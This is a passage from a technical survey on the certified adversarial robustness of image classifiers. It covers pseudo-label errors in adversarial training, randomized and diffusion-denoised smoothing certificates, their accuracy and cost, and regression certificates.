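If the ordinary network in the self-training experiment were as accurate on the extra images as on test images, about 24,000 of its 500,000 pseudo-labels would be wrong. Pseudo-label errors differ from random label flips because similar images tend to receive the same wrong label. If the network mistakes one kind of small dog for a cat, most pictures of that kind will be labeled "cat", with few correct labels nearby to offset the errors. A second classifier trained on these labels will learn the same mistake, and a confidence threshold will not filter out the wrong labels if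 the first network is confident in them.

Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) argue in *FrameShield* that adversarial training makes pseudo-label errors worse. They study surveillance videos whose labels record whether an anomaly, such as a fight or an accident, happens but not when. Their first model learns from these labels and assigns a pseudo-label to every 16-frame chunk of the anomalous videos. They then train adversarially on the chunks.

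Suppose a chunk that shows a fight has the pseudo-label "normal". The adversarial search makes the chunk look even more anomalous to the model, because that raises the loss most. The weight update then trains the model to classify this exaggerated anomaly as normal. Nafez and colleagues argue that such contradictory signals make the decision boundary unstable.

The attack also changes the influence of correct labels. With two classes and logistic loss, a label's influence on the weights is roughly proportional to the probability the model gives to the other class. If a chunk's true class has a score of 2 and the attack can shift the score by 1.5, the attack raises the influence of a wrong label from 0.88 to 0.97 and that of a correct label from 0.12 to 0.38. When correct labels outnumber wrong ones among similar inputs, adversarial training therefore strengthens the majority's influence,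 which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that it resists random label flips. The FrameShield argument is more convincing when most of the labels for one kind of input are wrong.

To reduce the errors, Nafez and colleagues add synthetic anomalies with exact labels. They distort an object in a normal video and move the distorted patch along a curve from frame to frame. The table gives detection scores on anomalous videos under attack at radius 0.5/255. A score of 50 is chance, and a score near 0 means the attack has reversed the model's ranking of normal and anomalous frames.

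| Anomalies in adversarial training | TAD | UCF-Crime | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, with pseudo-labels | 7.1 | 15.4 | 21.7 |
| Synthetic, with exact labels | 18.7 | 39.4 | 49.7 |
| Both | 30.0 | 53.4 | 60.2 |

Pseudo-labels alone give almost no protection, but they clearly help when combined with exact labels. The synthetic anomalies also add more varied training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of label errors.

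Changing the threshold for calling a chunk anomalous gives better evidence. On the ShanghaiTech data set, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the score without an attack from 62.3 to 65.6, but reduced the score under attack from 61.9 to 21.7. Raising it to 0.7 had a similar effect under attack. The synthetic anomalies were the same throughout, so a change in pseudo-labels can greatly reduce robustness while having little effect on the score without an attack. Nafez and colleagues do not report how many labels were wrong at each threshold. Adversarial training with exact labels for every frame scored 67.2 under attack on ShanghaiTech, about five points above their full method.

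Recent work on label correction without adversarial training tries to stop errors from reinforcing themselves. Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, reserve a small set of images with verified labels (5,000 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10). They use part of it to train a small network that corrects labels and the rest to check the results. After each round, the new label is a weighted average of the recorded label and all the corrections so far. With the best possible weights, this average can't have a higher expected loss than the best single correction, since all the weight could go to that correction. In practice, they have to estimate the weights from the verified images.

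Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, use no verified labels. They judge a label by how well it agrees with the network's prediction and also take the image's nearest neighbours into account. They separately handle images that belong to none of the classes, because every available label would be wrong. Either method could supply the labels for adversarial training, but similar images may all be mislabelled in the same way, so neighbours cannot protect against shared errors as a verified set does.

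### Which regression conditions carry over

The regression theory assumes that noise averages to zero. The corresponding assumption in classification is that the true class is the most common label among similar images. This holds when 80% of labels are flipped at random among ten classes, but not when 60% of cat images are labeled as dogs.

In classification, the counterpart of small sup-norm error is less strict in one way. If the true class has probability 0.9 in a two-class problem, an estimate of that probability can be wrong by almost 0.4 and still give the correct pseudo-label. In regression, the full error would carry over to the network. But where the two classes are about equally likely, even a tiny error can change the label, so classification also needs a margin, meaning that few inputs lie in such regions. For nearest neighbours, separation between the classes provides this margin.

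Instead of the input density being positive everywhere, test inputs must lie near correctly labelled training inputs. This requirement is weaker because it doesn't apply to regions where no inputs occur, but test photographs probably don't lie close enough to correctly labelled training photographs for the nearest-neighbour guarantee to hold.

Reusing the training data to estimate labels is riskier in classification. Imaizumi's theorem for squared loss allows this reuse because its sup-norm condition rules out an estimate that copies the noise. A labelling network has no such safeguard, so if it trains long enough to memorise the recorded labels, its predictions repeat their errors. Robust self-training avoids this problem for the extra images because the first network was not trained on them. The relabelling methods depend on networks learning common patterns before they memorise exceptions.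 Experiments support this tendency, but no theorem here guarantees it.

Pseudo-labels that assign a single class cannot be continuous, since they must jump at the boundary between classes. Targets computed at the perturbed point also matter less for photographs than in regression. The relabelling methods do not use them, and none of these experiments tests whether evaluating the labelling network at the perturbed image would improve robustness.

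## Denoised smoothing and its robustness certificates

The robust accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier is measured against particular attacks, so a stronger attack could lower it. A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes a model's prediction. For large image classifiers, most certificates come from randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the model's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. Denoised smoothing cleans each copy before classifying it, so the denoising applies to inputs rather than training targets.

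### From a vote to a certified radius

Earlier work had already proved guarantees for this kind of vote, but they understated its robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact radius for Gaussian noise. Their procedure starts from any classifier, called the base classifier, and an input x:

1. Make 100 copies of x and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Classify the copies and note the most common class.
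2. Make and classify 100,000 new noisy copies, and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the probability that the base classifier assigns a noisy copy to that class. The bound comes from the binomial distribution and has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If p is above one half, return the class with a certified radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

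Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.64. No perturbation of Euclidean length below 0.64 can change the class that wins the vote.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on x, and moving x moves the whole cloud. If 90% of the cloud starts in the region where the base classifier predicts "cat", the "cat" vote falls fastest when that region has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. The boundary is then 1.28σ from x, which is 0.64 for σ = 0.5. If x moves 0.3 towards it, "cat" still gets 75% of the votes. If x moves 0.64, the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary and the vote is tied. The vote falls more slowly for any other region, so "cat" keeps its majority whenever x moves less than 0.64.

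The argument uses no information about the base classifier except the probability p. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the base classifier might have that flat boundary.

Certified radii are hard to compare with the earlier robust accuracies, because the radii are Euclidean distances and the accuracies are based on the largest change to any pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. A certified radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to about 2.3/255 to every value, or much larger changes to a few values.

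### A proof with a chosen error probability

Nobody can compute the exact probability that a neural network votes for a class under noise, so the certificate uses a lower bound estimated from a sample of noisy copies. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies vote for the class, the lower bound is 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.632. If 90 of 100 copies do, the same share gives a lower bound of about 0.78 and a radius of 0.38. The 0.1% chance of error comes from the random draws of noise, so an attacker cannot raise it without predicting those draws.

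*LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes networks with deterministic certificates, argues that even this error rate is too high for security-critical uses and that lowering it would take many more copies. But with 90,000 votes out of 100,000, reducing the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million without adding copies only lowers the radius from 0.632 to about 0.628.

The number of copies matters more for large radii. Even if the classifier assigns every copy to the same class, the largest radius the procedure can certify is about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and 3.2σ with 10,000. Certifying a larger radius therefore usually requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

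A certified prediction can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. In the terms used earlier to define robustness, this measure compares the prediction at the perturbed input with the true label at the original input.

### Why ordinary classifiers need help

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, over 40 times the certified radius of 0.64. A classifier trained on clean photographs had no images this noisy in its training data, so its votes scatter over many classes or concentrate on a wrong one.

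Cohen and colleagues solved this by training the base classifier on noisy images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their classifier reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 67% ordinary accuracy. This approach requires training a new classifier for each noise level, so it cannot certify an existing classifier.

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean image from a noisy one, in front of an unchanged pretrained classifier. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and classifier together form a function from noisy images to classes, and the proof allows any such function as the base classifier. A poor denoiser lowers p and shrinks the radius, or makes the procedure abstain, but it does not invalidate the proof. The guarantee covers only the combined system with its vote, so it does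 not protect images sent straight to the pretrained classifier.

### Pixel error and stability

Salman and colleagues compared two losses for training the denoiser D. The first is the pixel error, the average of

‖D(x + noise) − x‖².

The denoiser that minimises this loss returns the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. This average tends to be blurred, and the lost detail may be what distinguishes one class from another.

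The second is the stability loss. The classifier first labels the clean image x. The denoiser D is then trained so that the classifier gives D(x + noise) the same label, with cross-entropy measuring the disagreement. The target is therefore a pseudo-label that stays fixed as the noise varies. Training needs no recorded labels, but if the classifier labels a clean image of a cat as a dog, the denoiser learns to preserve that mistake.

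Training with the stability loss requires gradients through the classifier, and so access to its weights. When they lacked this access, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers and relied on it also working with the target classifier. The table gives certified accuracy for the better denoisers and for classifiers trained on noisy images, as in Cohen and colleagues' work.

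| Data set and radius | No denoiser | Denoiser, no access to weights | Denoiser, access to weights | Classifier trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 7% | 45% | 56% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 3% | 20% | 41% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% | 13% | 19% | 21% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |

Access to the weights doubled certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 but made little difference on ImageNet. With access, denoised smoothing came within four points of the noise-trained classifier on CIFAR-10 but remained far behind it on ImageNet.

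The stability loss gave higher certified accuracy than pixel error on both data sets. On CIFAR-10, training with it from the start worked best. On ImageNet this took too much computation, so Salman and colleagues trained for pixel error first and then fine-tuned for stability. The images from the fine-tuned denoisers look worse to people. For example, a denoised elephant has artefacts that are absent from the version trained only on pixel error. Training for stability favours changes that help the classifier, even if they make the image less like the original photograph.

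The denoiser also raised certified accuracy on four commercial image-recognition services whose weights were hidden. To save money, these tests used only 100 noisy copies per image, with σ = 0.25. At the usual error probability, this limits the certified radius to less than 0.38, even if the service gives every copy the same label.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser instead of training one. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, so they have already learned to denoise images at many noise levels.

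At step t of its schedule, a diffusion model expects an image of the form

√αₜ x + √(1 − αₜ) × standard Gaussian noise,

where αₜ falls from near 1 towards 0 as t increases. Smoothing produces x plus noise of standard deviation σ instead. Dividing the model's expected input by √αₜ puts it in the same form, with a noise variance of (1 − αₜ)/αₜ. The method therefore works as follows for each noisy copy:

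1. Find the step t at which (1 − αₜ)/αₜ = σ².
2. Multiply the noisy copy by √αₜ.
3. Run the diffusion model once and take its estimate of the clean image.
4. Classify that estimate.

Pixel values in these models run from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 scale becomes σ = 1. The matching step has αₜ = 0.5, and the copy is multiplied by about 0.71.

The table shows certified accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each.

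| σ | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros occur at radii above the limit of 3.2σ. At radius 0.5, the best result is more than twice the earlier denoisers' 33%. Part of the gain comes from a much stronger classifier, which was also trained on additional images. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained only on that data set and then fine-tuned on denoised images reached 63.8% at radius 0.5, so a large gain remains without the additional images.

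Training a denoiser on many noise levels also helps. Carlini and colleagues trained one diffusion model only on noise with σ = 0.5 and another on the full range of noise levels. When the models denoised CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.5, the same classifier recognised 60.1% of the images from the first model and 72.3% from the second.

### Details that were not in the original

Heavy noise destroys information, and a denoiser can fill the gap with details from the wrong class. Carlini and colleagues found that this happens especially when the diffusion model removes noise over many steps, because each step adds a little fresh noise and then generates detail to replace what was lost. The results look realistic but can show a different object. Denoising in a single step gives a blurrier image that is usually closer to the original, and is much faster.

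The disadvantage of multiple steps depends on the sampler. With a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, one classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images denoised at σ = 1.0 rose from 35.8% to 53.8%. This sampler needed 35 passes through the diffusion model for every noisy copy, so certification takes much more compute.

A consistent error can also produce a certificate for the wrong class. If the denoiser turns most noisy copies of a cat image into images of dogs, the procedure can correctly certify that small perturbations will not change the answer "dog". This counts as a failure in certified accuracy, but a user who doesn't know the right answer can't tell that the certified one is wrong.

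Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, adapt the classifier to errors in the diffusion model's noise estimates. The denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error, so the classifier receives images unlike those it trained on. This covariate shift grows with σ.

Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned classifiers on images with random noise added and then removed by a denoiser. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that makes the denoised image especially hard to classify, by moving the noise in the direction that raises the loss, then train the classifier on the result with its recorded label. This is a form of adversarial training in which the search changes the noise that goes into the denoiser instead of attacking the image directly.

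| ImageNet classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 23% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned on adversarial noise | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |

These figures come from only 100 test images, so each percentage point is one image. The improvement over random noise is consistent across the radii, but its size is uncertain. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, adversarial noise raised certified accuracy from 57.0% to 62.8% at radius 0.5 and from 42.8% to 46.6% at radius 1.0. It made no difference at radius 0.25.

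### Denoising that looks at the input more than once

One-shot denoising uses a single noisy version of the image. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) start from pure noise and guide the diffusion model towards the input over several steps. At each guided step, they mix some of the original image into the model's current estimate and then add noise.

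Each such step gives a perturbation another chance to influence the result, so the certificate has to account for all of them. Shpilevskiy and colleagues do this with differential privacy, a theory of how much a randomised output can reveal about its input. Looking at an image several times with noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on reveals as much as one look with noise

1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …).

For example, four noisy observations of the image at noise level 2 count as one at noise level 1. The method keeps a running total and stops observing the image before the total exceeds the equivalent of one observation at the chosen σ. The usual radius formula then applies.

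The guided method was tested on 250 ImageNet images, with certified accuracy reported only at radius zero, meaning the share of images classified correctly without abstaining. At σ = 2.0, the guided method with five votes per noisy copy scored 32.0%, compared with 26.8% for one-shot denoising. DensePure, an earlier method that runs multi-step denoising several times and takes a vote, scored 31.2%, also with five votes. At σ = 1.0, one-shot denoising scored higher than the guided method, 62.0% to 60.4%. Guidance therefore seems to help mainly when a single denoising pass would leave too little detail, and it improves only slightly on DensePure.

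The printed algorithm also conflicts with the proof, because it starts the budget at 1/σ instead of 1/σ². This makes the budget too large when σ is above 1, and at σ = 2 it is twice what the certificate allows. If the experiments used the printed version, the result at σ = 2.0 is too favourable.

### Choosing the noise for each image

Some images stay recognisable under heavy noise and others do not, so a single noise level σ suits neither group well. But if σ varies between images, an attacker might perturb an image to change its σ and thereby change the vote. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proved that the certificate still holds as long as σ is constant within the certified radius.

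Their system therefore takes two votes. The first chooses σ from a short list and certifies a radius within which that choice cannot change. The second classifies the image with the chosen σ and certifies its own radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two error probabilities are added. A proof checker has verified the theory in the formal language Lean.

The next table gives their ImageNet results. Multiscale is an earlier method that also varies σ. The two methods with a fixed σ use Carlini and colleagues' approach without fine-tuning.

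| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing beats Multiscale by up to seven points at the middle radii. However, a fixed σ of 0.5 does slightly better than dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, even without fine-tuning. The advantage of dual smoothing is that it can also certify some images at radius 2.0, where σ = 0.5 certifies none. It takes about 60% longer than ordinary smoothing, at 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 14.1.

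### The highest certified accuracies

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, May 2026) includes a comparison in which DensePure, from 2022, still ranks first on ImageNet at radii 1.0 and 2.0. The table combines figures from that comparison with the best results from the other smoothing methods discussed here.

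| Data set | Radius | Certified accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 74% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 67.0% | DensePure |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 42.2% | DensePure |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 29% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 79.3% | Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 65.5% | Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 46.6% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |

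No single system achieves all of these results, because most papers report the result from the best noise level for each radius. The classifiers and test samples also differ, so gaps of a few points mean little.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues report higher figures on CIFAR-10 without smoothing, including 84.5% at radius 0.25 and 78.2% at 0.5. A pretrained network converts each image into features, and their classifier fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. They prove a formula for a distance within which the features can move without changing the predicted class. To convert this distance into a radius for the image, they also need to know how much the network can amplify a small change. They estimate this with CLEVER, a method that does not give a proven upper limit. If the estimate is too low, the radius is too large, so these figures are not certified in the same sense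 as those from smoothing.

### The cost of certification

Certification is slow because every noisy copy requires a pass through the whole system. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. At that speed, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours (*RRISE*, 2026).

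Using a diffusion model adds to this time. Emmanouilidis and colleagues measured about 3 minutes per ImageNet image for ordinary smoothing, 26 minutes with one-shot diffusion denoising and 36 minutes for DensePure. At 26 minutes each, the same 50,000 images would take one machine almost two and a half years.

Making a prediction without computing its radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image, but it abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also raise the abstention rate by perturbing images so that the vote is nearly tied, even within the certified radius.

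Two methods from 2026 try to avoid most of the sampling. One, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), approximates the network by a linear function near the input and calculates how noise would spread its outputs. It then draws samples from this approximate distribution, which takes very little computation. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, the method was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing. Its confidence bound accounts for the sampling error but not the approximation error. The linear approximation assumes small noise, whereas smoothing noise is much larger than the certified perturbations. The resulting radius is therefore reliable only if the approximation does not overstate the winning class's probability.

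*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, then calibrates its predictions on held-out images to obtain radii that hold with high probability. Such calibration normally guarantees an error rate averaged over images similar to the held-out ones, whereas Cohen and colleagues' procedure limits the error probability for each image, including unusual ones.

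## What estimated labels contribute to certified robustness

A smoothing certificate holds for any base classifier, so wrong or estimated training labels cannot invalidate it. They do affect the size of the certified radius and whether the certified class is correct.

### Cleaning targets and cleaning inputs

The table compares training on a preliminary estimate Ŷ, which cleans targets, with denoised smoothing, which cleans inputs.

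| | Cleaning targets | Cleaning inputs |
|---|---|---|
| What is noisy | The recorded targets | The copies of the input made for the vote |
| Source of the noise | Natural errors of unknown size | Gaussian noise added on purpose, with known σ |
| When cleaning happens | Once, before training | At every prediction, for every noisy copy |
| What the cleaner must achieve | A small error at every input an attack can reach | Images that the classifier recognises in most copies |
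| Guarantee | The network's largest error shrinks as the sample grows | The prediction for one input cannot change within a stated radius |

The label estimate Ŷ and a single-step diffusion denoiser can both be conditional means. Ŷ estimates the average target for a given input, and the denoiser, as Hedayatnia and colleagues write it, estimates the average clean image for a given noisy one. A regression network should predict the average target, but an average of clean images may not look like any of them. Suppose clean inputs are −1 or +1, equally often, and the added noise has standard deviation 1. For a noisy value of 0.5, the average clean input is about 0.46, a value that never appears in the classifier's clean data.

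Developers can test a denoiser by adding noise to clean images and comparing its output with the originals, but an analyst has no clean targets to compare the estimated labels Ŷ with.

If a poor denoiser lowers the winning class's share of the votes from 90% to 60%, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 falls from 0.64 to 0.13 but remains valid. This drop is a warning that the denoiser is poor. There is no such warning when the estimated labels Ŷ are poor, because the network learns to reproduce their errors.

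### From sup-norm error to stability

Imaizumi describes the robustness gained from adversarial training in terms of sup-norm convergence. The connection takes one line. Let s be the largest gap between a network f and the true function f\*. For any two inputs x and x′,

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ |f(x′) − f\*(x′)| + |f\*(x′) − f\*(x)| + |f\*(x) − f(x)| ≤ 2s + |f\*(x′) − f\*(x)|.

In the running example, f\*(x) = 2x. If s = 0.05 and an attack moves the input by 0.02, the prediction changes by at most 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. It can change by that much if the network is 0.05 too low at x and 0.05 too high at x′.

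The same reasoning applies to a classifier that estimates a class probability. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.8 at x and changes by at most 0.1 within the attack radius. An estimate accurate to within 0.05 throughout that radius stays at least 0.65, so the classifier keeps predicting "cat".

This bound holds for every input at once and needs no noisy copies, but it does not certify a particular trained network. The error s is unknown because f\* is unknown, and the average error is much easier to estimate from recorded targets than the largest error. The other term requires a limit on how fast f\* changes, which no finite data set can establish.

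Imaizumi's theorem does not give the missing value of s, because it bounds only the expected squared error over possible training samples, with an unspecified constant, and assumes that training finds the exact minimiser. Even if that expectation were known to be 0.0025, up to 4% of training samples could still lead to an error above 0.25, and the network at hand might have been trained on one of them.

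An analyst could avoid the unknown f\* by using Ŷ in its place. If D is the largest gap between the network and Ŷ, then

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ 2D + |Ŷ(x′) − Ŷ(x)|.

Everything here is computable in principle, but the analyst needs a proven upper limit on D over the whole domain. The gradient search used in training can't provide one because it can miss the largest gap. The resulting certificate would also cover only stability, so a certified network could still be wrong if Ŷ is wrong.

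### Pseudo-labels and stability training

In classification, estimated labels have raised certified accuracy in experiments. Smoothing reduces robust classification to classifying noisy images well, as Cohen and colleagues point out, and extra training images can help with that. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested robust self-training both with TRADES and with a method designed for smoothing, called stability training. For an image x with label y, the stability-training loss is

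−log p(y | x) + 6 × the average of KL(p(· | x), p(· | x + noise)).

Here p denotes the network's class probabilities, KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the noise has σ = 0.25. Only the first term, which is evaluated at the clean image, uses the label. The method does not search for a worst-case input, so it is not adversarial training.

For the extra data, Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else. They removed near-duplicates of test images from the Tiny Images collection, then took the 50,000 images that the classifier most confidently assigned to each CIFAR-10 class. They used an ordinary network with 96.0% test accuracy to pseudo-label these images. Many of the images selected as "frog" or "deer" show neither animal.

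With the 500,000 extra images, certified accuracy at radius 0.435 rose from 58.6% to 63.8%, and the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%. A Euclidean radius of 0.435 covers changes of 2/255 to every pixel value. Across radii, certified accuracy rose by three to five points. The choice of loss mattered more at larger radii. Without extra images, switching from simple training on noisy images to stability training raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 13 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by about three points.

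The TRADES version gained about seven points of accuracy under attack, in line with the figures from Raghunathan and colleagues. The extra images also prevented robust overfitting. Without them, Carmon and colleagues had to stop training early to reach 54.1%.

SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, has about 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones. All of them are labelled, so researchers can measure how much harm wrong pseudo-labels do. Carmon and colleagues hid the extra labels and replaced them with pseudo-labels from a network trained on the core set. The table gives certified accuracy.

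| Extra images | Radius 0 | Radius 0.22 | Radius 0.435 | Radius 0.555 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 80.2% | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| With pseudo-labels | 93.2% | 84.5% | 69.7% | 59.5% |
| With true labels | 93.6% | 84.9% | 70.0% | 59.8% |

Pseudo-labels provided almost all the benefit of true labels. The result was similar for adversarial training, where accuracy under attack at radius 4/255 was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels. But only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, so the comparison covers only very accurate pseudo-labels.

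Two other experiments used worse data. With only 8,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images to train the labelling network, both versions of self-training still roughly matched training on all 50,000 labels without extra images. The classifier that selected the extra images had used all the labels, so this result somewhat overstates what 8,000 labels can achieve. When Carmon and colleagues diluted the extra data with random pictures, stability training was the more sensitive version. Both versions still gained when half the extra images were relevant, but stability training did worse than with no extra images when a fifth or fewer were.

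### Why some wrong pseudo-labels do little harm

Carmon and colleagues analysed the same two-cloud setting as Uesato and colleagues. The classes have labels +1 and −1, and their inputs form Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ. Multiplying each input by its label and averaging gives an estimate of the direction μ, and this estimate defines a linear classifier. With few labels, the classifier might be right only two thirds of the time.

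If the first classifier then labels a large unlabelled set, the correct pseudo-labels contribute 2/3 of μ and the wrong ones subtract 1/3, so the new average still contains μ/3. Most of the random variation averages out. The shorter length doesn't matter, because a linear classifier's decisions depend only on direction. The new classifier can therefore be far more accurate and robust than the one that labelled its data.

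In this model, robustness takes many more inputs than ordinary accuracy, but no more labels. Carmon and colleagues prove that it is enough to have 72 times as many unlabelled inputs as the corresponding supervised result has labelled ones. If only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs belongs to either class, the total needed grows by a factor of 1/α², so it quadruples when half of them are relevant.

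The argument depends on the clouds' simple shape, in which every correct label supports the same direction. It does not cover pseudo-label errors concentrated on one kind of image.

### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, brought adversarial training, smoothing and pseudo-labels together. Their attack targets the average prediction over noisy copies, which is closer to the vote than the base network's prediction for a single image. Each training step works as follows:

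1. Draw between one and eight samples of Gaussian noise.
2. Search within a Euclidean radius of the image x for the point x′ at which the average probability of x's label, over the noisy copies of x′, is lowest.
3. Train the network to predict that label on the same noisy copies of x′.

Attacking the base network instead gave lower certified accuracy, even when they added noise to the attacked images before training on them.

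For self-training, they used the same 500,000 images and pseudo-labels as Carmon and colleagues and multiplied the loss on those images by 0.1, 0.5 or 1. They also tried pre-training on a shrunken version of ImageNet with its recorded labels. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
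| Noisy images only (Cohen and colleagues) | 61% | 43% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| Adversarial | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| Adversarial, with pre-training | 80% | 62% | 38% | 30% | 19% |
| Adversarial, with pseudo-labels | 80% | 63% | 40% | 29% | 19% |
| Adversarial, with both | 81% | 63% | 37% | 29% | 18% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement. Pseudo-labelled images add seven points at radius 0.25 and five at 0.5, but almost nothing at 1.5 and above. Pre-training helps about as much, and combining the two adds little, which suggests the benefit comes from training on more images. Each figure is the best from a large set of trained models, so differences of one or two points mean little.

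At radius 0.25, these results are slightly above the 79.3% that a fine-tuned classifier reached behind a diffusion denoiser. At radius 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues' result of 46.6% is much higher. Their classifier trains on recorded labels, but the method would also allow adding pseudo-labelled images.

### Certified wrong answers

Wrong pseudo-labels can lead to certified wrong answers, just as consistent denoising errors can. Smoothing certificates guarantee only "invariance under *additive* perturbations" (*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, 2025). For example, a classifier may learn from its pseudo-labels to call a small breed of dog "cat". If it labels 99% of the noisy copies of a picture of that breed "cat" at σ = 0.25, the procedure certifies "cat" within a radius of 0.58.

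A large certified radius is no evidence that the label is right, because a consistent labelling error can also enlarge the radius. Stability training and adversarial training both extend a label to the region around its image, so when similar images share a wrong label, the vote for that label becomes more one-sided.

Certified accuracy counts such errors as failures only if the test labels are correct. If the same network labelled the test images, the errors would count as certified successes. Estimated labels are therefore much safer in training data than in test data.

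### Certificates for regression

Regression has no classes to vote on, so the simplest substitute is to average the model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) describes this kind of averaging as a defence that does not require retraining the base regressor. But if the outputs are unbounded, one extreme value can move the average arbitrarily far.

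Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, let the user specify a range of acceptable outputs and the probability P with which an output must fall inside it. If at least a share p of the noisy copies give acceptable outputs, the requirement still holds when an attacker moves the input by up to

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and P = 0.9, the radius is 0.52. At P = 0.5, the formula is the same as for classification with two classes, "acceptable" and "unacceptable". This result covers a single noisy evaluation of the model. The result for averages requires bounded outputs.

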